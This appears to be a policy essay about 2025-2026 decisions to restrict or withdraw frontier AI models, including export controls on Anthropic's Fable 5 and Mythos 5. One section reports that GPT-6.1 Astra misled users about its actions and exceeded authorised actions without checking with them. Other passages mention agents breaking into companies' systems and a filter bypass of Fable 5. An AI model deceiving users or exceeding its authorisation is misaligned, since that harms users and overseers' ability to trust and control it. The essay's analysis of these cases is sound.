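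According to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, OpenAI first released Astra to a limited number of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT subscribers within days. Astra refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing working code to exploit a vulnerability. OpenAI planned to give vetted security specialists fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, even if the work was unrelated to security. When that happens to a customer who connects software directly to the model, the task stops.

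Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI published its view at each stage, so outsiders can see how that view changed. But OpenAI, which had to settle the doubt, also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and had the final say on whether the safeguards were sufficient.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was better at writing and at long tasks, but it misled users more often about what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that it also tended to do more than users had authorised, without first checking with them.

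OpenAI refused this model because of how it behaved, whereas the concern about its predecessor, Astra, was what hackers could do with it. Comparing the new model with Astra set a stricter standard than comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in June, because Astra had kept to its authorised target much better than Sol in the OpenAI test mentioned earlier. A model that behaved somewhat worse than Astra could still have been better than Sol, so OpenAI may have refused a model that it would have accepted a few months earlier. Outsiders cannot check this because Jain's published remarks include no figure for the bar.

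The refusal probably did little harm to OpenAI's customers, since the company had introduced two other GPT-6 models the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI was also under heavy scutiny after its agents had broken into other companies' systems, so another scandal would have been damaging. The case shows that a developer can reject its own product without a regulator's order, but a harder test would be a developer that had nothing else to sell and was behind a rival.

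OpenAI does not seem to have planned to clear GPT-6.1 after further testing. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reported that the company would reuse the model's base for further training and for new GPT-6 models, and would study what had caused the problems. More training might make a model honest or only make its dishonesty harder to notice, so a better score on the same tests would be weak evidence that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

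### What developers promise to do

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training more capable models, even if competitors did not, when it could not put the required safeguards in place. Under version 3 of its policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

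That worry is reasonable, but the new condition is very hard to meet. Only one developer can be significantly ahead of all the others, so if every developer adopted this rule, at most one would pause at any time. Pausing also uses up the lead, so a developer three months ahead could stop for three months at most, and for less if it wanted to stay ahead. It would also have to estimate its lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models.

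The change concerns training, and Anthropic can still decide not to release a model. Developers may also do more than they have promised. In August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards throughout training. Anthropic's models were strong competitors at the time, so a developer can evidently pause briefly without a commanding lead.

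Some policies also let a developer relax its safeguards because of what a rival does. Stelling and colleagues found such clauses in the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reasoned in its policy that if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own model would add little risk, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Similarly, Meta's framework commits it to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the commitment would not apply if a rival's model could enable the same catastrophe.

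OpenAI's version has more conditions. Before relaxing its requirements, the company must confirm that the risks have actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. These limits are useful, and the announcement would at least let people object. But if two developers with this clause each responded to the other, both could lower their standards until they were only slightly above those of the least careful company.

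Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use.

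The scores for promises to stop are more relevant to uncertain cases. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest, at only 50%, and the other eight developers scored 25% or less. OpenAI promises to halt further development at its Critical thresholds but does not address withdrawing a model it has already released. xAI "may temporarily" shut down a system if its risks are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves xAI free to decide that almost any risk is justified. No developer set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. Outsiders therefore have no figure to check against when a company says its safeguards are sufficient.

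These percentages warrant some caution because the researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes stricter risk management, and measured the frameworks against a standard that one of them had helped write. They also scored written commitments, which may be stronger or weaker than a company's actual practice. The study first appeared in December 2025, and its account of Anthropic's promises mostly reflects the policy before the February change. In a later version, the researchers credit Anthropic with explaining that change at length, which other developers had not always done when they weakened their own policies. xAI, for example, had replaced "would" with "may" in several places without a clear justification.

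### The refusal to widen access to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers got similar tools. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, by thezvi, discusses press reports that Anthropic then wanted to admit more companies and the White House refused. Anthropic complied, although it was unclear whether the government had any legal power to stop it.

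The White House does not appear to have published any reasons for the refusal. Each new participant can repair more software but also creates another opportunity for a leak. The European Union had been pressing for access for its own important companies, so the refusal may have left European defenders waiting while American ones worked. As thezvi notes, the decision could reflect a worry about security or a quarrel with the Europeans, and nobody outside the discussions can tell which. The policy analyst Neil Chilson thought the refusal did little harm but set a worrying precedent, because informal decisions favour well-connected companies.

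In May, Ball and Frazier (2026) examined in *Kicking the Tires* whether the president could require developers to submit their models for vetting. They considered three laws and found that none fitted. The most promising, the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets a president gather information about industry and direct companies to supply what national defence needs, but they argued that it does not clearly cover handing over an AI model for inspection. They proposed a voluntary test, lasting two or three weeks, before release. A federal cybersecurity agency could then help states and companies prepare for any dangers the test revealed.

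### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month later, the government relied on a law that Ball and Frazier had not discussed. Anthropic had launched two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong filters and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small group of security partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

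The US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 after its public release, so this was a withdrawal rather than a refusal to clear a model. The government had an opportunity to raise concerns before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says American and British officials took part in thousands of hours of pre-launch tests of the model's safeguards.

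Both sides agree that someone outside Anthropic had found a way past some of Fable 5's filters. Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified the source as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was and what happened before the letter arrived.

Much of the government's account comes from David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports Sacks's claim that the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government used export controls as a last resort. Anthropic's public statements do not mention such a request, so this part of the account comes only from the government's side.

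Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It described the bypass as narrow and said it had exposed a few minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. These comparisons come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result.

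Independent experts mostly took Anthropic's side. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that more than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the controls. Some of them may depend on such models for their work, and none of them would normally have seen classified evidence. Still, the government published nothing that would let people test its claim.

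In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's AI testing centre. Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Both statements could be true if the centre thought the safeguards were strong, but not strong enough for such a dangerous model. Only the centre's findings could settle this, and they do not appear to be public.

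### The standard implied by the withdrawal

Anthropic warned that if a narrow bypass of its safeguards were enough to recall a model, that standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by every leading developer. It suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to bypasses. It had said so at the launch, and it expected that someone would eventually find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A regulator that required filters nobody could get past would therefore refuse every capable model.

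The government could have defended a narrower standard. A failed filter matters more when the model behind it is unusually capable, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. Someone had found the bypass within three days, which suggests that other people might find more. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is useful for judging what this bypass added to existing risks, but it is a poor guide to what another bypass might expose.

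But the government did not apply even this narrower standard consistently. Rozenshtein says the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that some suspected officials of targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February. The suspicion is unproven, but a published standard would have made it much easier to confirm or dismiss.

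After the dispute, Anthropic and several partners began to draft a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. Their proposal asks four questions:

- How far does the bypass take a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models?
- How many kinds of harmful task does it unlock?
- How much skill and effort does a user need to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find out about it?

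By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two questions. Anthropic has not published scores for the other two. The scale would help a regulator distinguish a minor leak from a general failure, but the first question again measures marginal risk, so a bypass of any one model would appear less serious if every developer's filters weakened together.

### How the controls ended

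The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, presumably because officials knew who would use it. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

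Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes the terms in Lutnick's second letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on releasing current and future models, and to disclose any malicious use of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had also updated its evaluation of the risk that these two models would reach the wrong users. It reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

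Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It can't have made the public much safer, whichever side was right. If Anthropic was right, the technique unlocked nothing that people couldn't get elsewhere, and if the government was right, other ways past the filters probably remained. Officials probably valued Anthropic's promise of earlier and wider government access to future models more than the filter. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no American law requires such approval.

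### The legal basis for the June controls

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that a transaction now needs a licence, without first seeking public comment. Officials have often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the June letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Kessler said that the letter, unlike a licence application, did not need review by other departments.

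The basic case for this power has some merit. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, points out that export controls have always covered software and technology as well as physical goods, and that a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible and thinks it fits the model's weights best. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so a control on the weights alone would have reached mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers who might have helped fix the bypass.

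Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises several objections to the order. Lutnick restricted people from every foreign country, though one of the provisions he cited concerns military-intelligence uses by only some countries, including China and Russia. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The order also rested on the assumption that using a model counts as an export. Under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States access to technology is an export only if that access "releases" the technology. A person who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but never its weights or source code. The export bureau said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

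The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign company might distil the model by collecting millions of its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the rules. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that a dangerous answer is itself controlled technology. That would avoid the problem of release, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers. For ordinary chatbot use, the objections look stronger than the government's case, although courts had not yet decided the question.

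Even if the order was lawful, it would be an unreliable way to screen models. It applied only to foreign nationals, but it affected everyone because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked nationality in advance could keep serving Americans, including American hackers. Export controls may not cover software that its maker has already published widely, so a developer that published a model's weights before officials acted might escape this power, even though nobody could then withdraw the model.

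A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. Congress exempted most decisions under the export-control act from the usual rules on judicial review, so a challenger has fewer arguments than it would against an ordinary agency decision. A restriction that lasts 18 days may also end before a court can rule on it.

### The government's say over GPT-5.6

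On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to roughly 20 customers approved by the administration. OpenAI said the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not cross the company's risk threshold and was better at finding and repairing flaws than at attacking. But it acknowledged that Sol might create unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and cited this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. OpenAI also said it was acting at the government's request, so it is hard to know what it would have done alone.

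OpenAI expected to widen access within weeks and objected to making the procedure permanent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral. A regulator can require a small release without choosing the customers, by setting conditions such as security checks and usage records and admitting every organisation that meets them. Representative Lori Trahan complained that officials were instead deciding company by company, with no law or process.

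The White House denied that it approves releases. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, quotes an official who called any testing voluntary and said companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. Two anonymous sources familiar with the matter told CNBC the opposite, and one said future limited releases would need explicit government approval for each partner.

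Kessler's testimony makes the official denial less convincing. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer supports the Center for American Progress's argument that the June controls created a licensing system in practice, though it does not prove that OpenAI acted out of fear.

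In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in performance. Sacks, who had defended withdrawing Fable 5 five weeks earlier, warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down". These views are consistent if he thought Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, but Kimi K3 weakened the case for holding back similar American models, because users could download it and no government could withdraw it.

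### How the decisions compare

In most of these cases, the developer had to resolve the uncertainty. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted that burden in their own policies. In the June cases, the government imposed it in practice, because access stayed limited until officials were satisfied.

| Case | What was enough to restrict the model | Baseline | What ended the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous ability | A fixed threshold | No delay, because the safeguards were ready at launch |
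| Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | The White House objected to wider access | Not public | Not public |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A reported bypass and an unpublished evaluation | Other public models for Anthropic; not public for the government | A new filter, Anthropic's commitments and an updated evaluation |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | A government request, along with OpenAI's own uncertainty | OpenAI's threshold, which it said the model did not cross | No published condition |
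| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out a Critical ability | A fixed threshold | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse behaviour than its predecessor | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI planned new models in its place |

The developers explained their decisions better than the government did. OpenAI published four statements on Astra in four weeks, which show which threshold it used and when it changed its mind. The public learned the wording of the Fable 5 letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Even less is public about the refusal to widen access to Mythos. But developers choose which reasons to publish, and a company that wants to sell a model will naturally describe its safeguards favourably.

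None of the restrictions had a fixed end date. The Fable 5 letter was to stay in force until another letter replaced it, and OpenAI promised wider access to GPT-5.6 only "in the coming weeks". The controls on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, shorter than OpenAI's own delay of Astra, but in mid-June Anthropic's customers could not have known whether to wait or move their work to another model.

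Only the Fable 5 order could be formally challenged, since Anthropic could apply for licences and other companies could sue. OpenAI's customers could not appeal against the shelving of GPT-6.1, although they could buy from a competitor. An informal request is the hardest decision to contest, because a court has no order to review and the company may say that it agreed. The export letter was better in this respect than the quieter interventions before and after it. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), from a group that helped draft the experts' open letter, accepts that states may regulate AI companies and asks for a more transparent process.

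Lutnick could have made his June order properly provisional with one more paragraph. He could have described the bypass in general terms, named a test that Anthropic's repaired filters had to pass, and let the licence requirement lapse after two weeks unless he renewed it and explained why. Anthropic would then have known on 12 June what it had to do to get its models back on sale.
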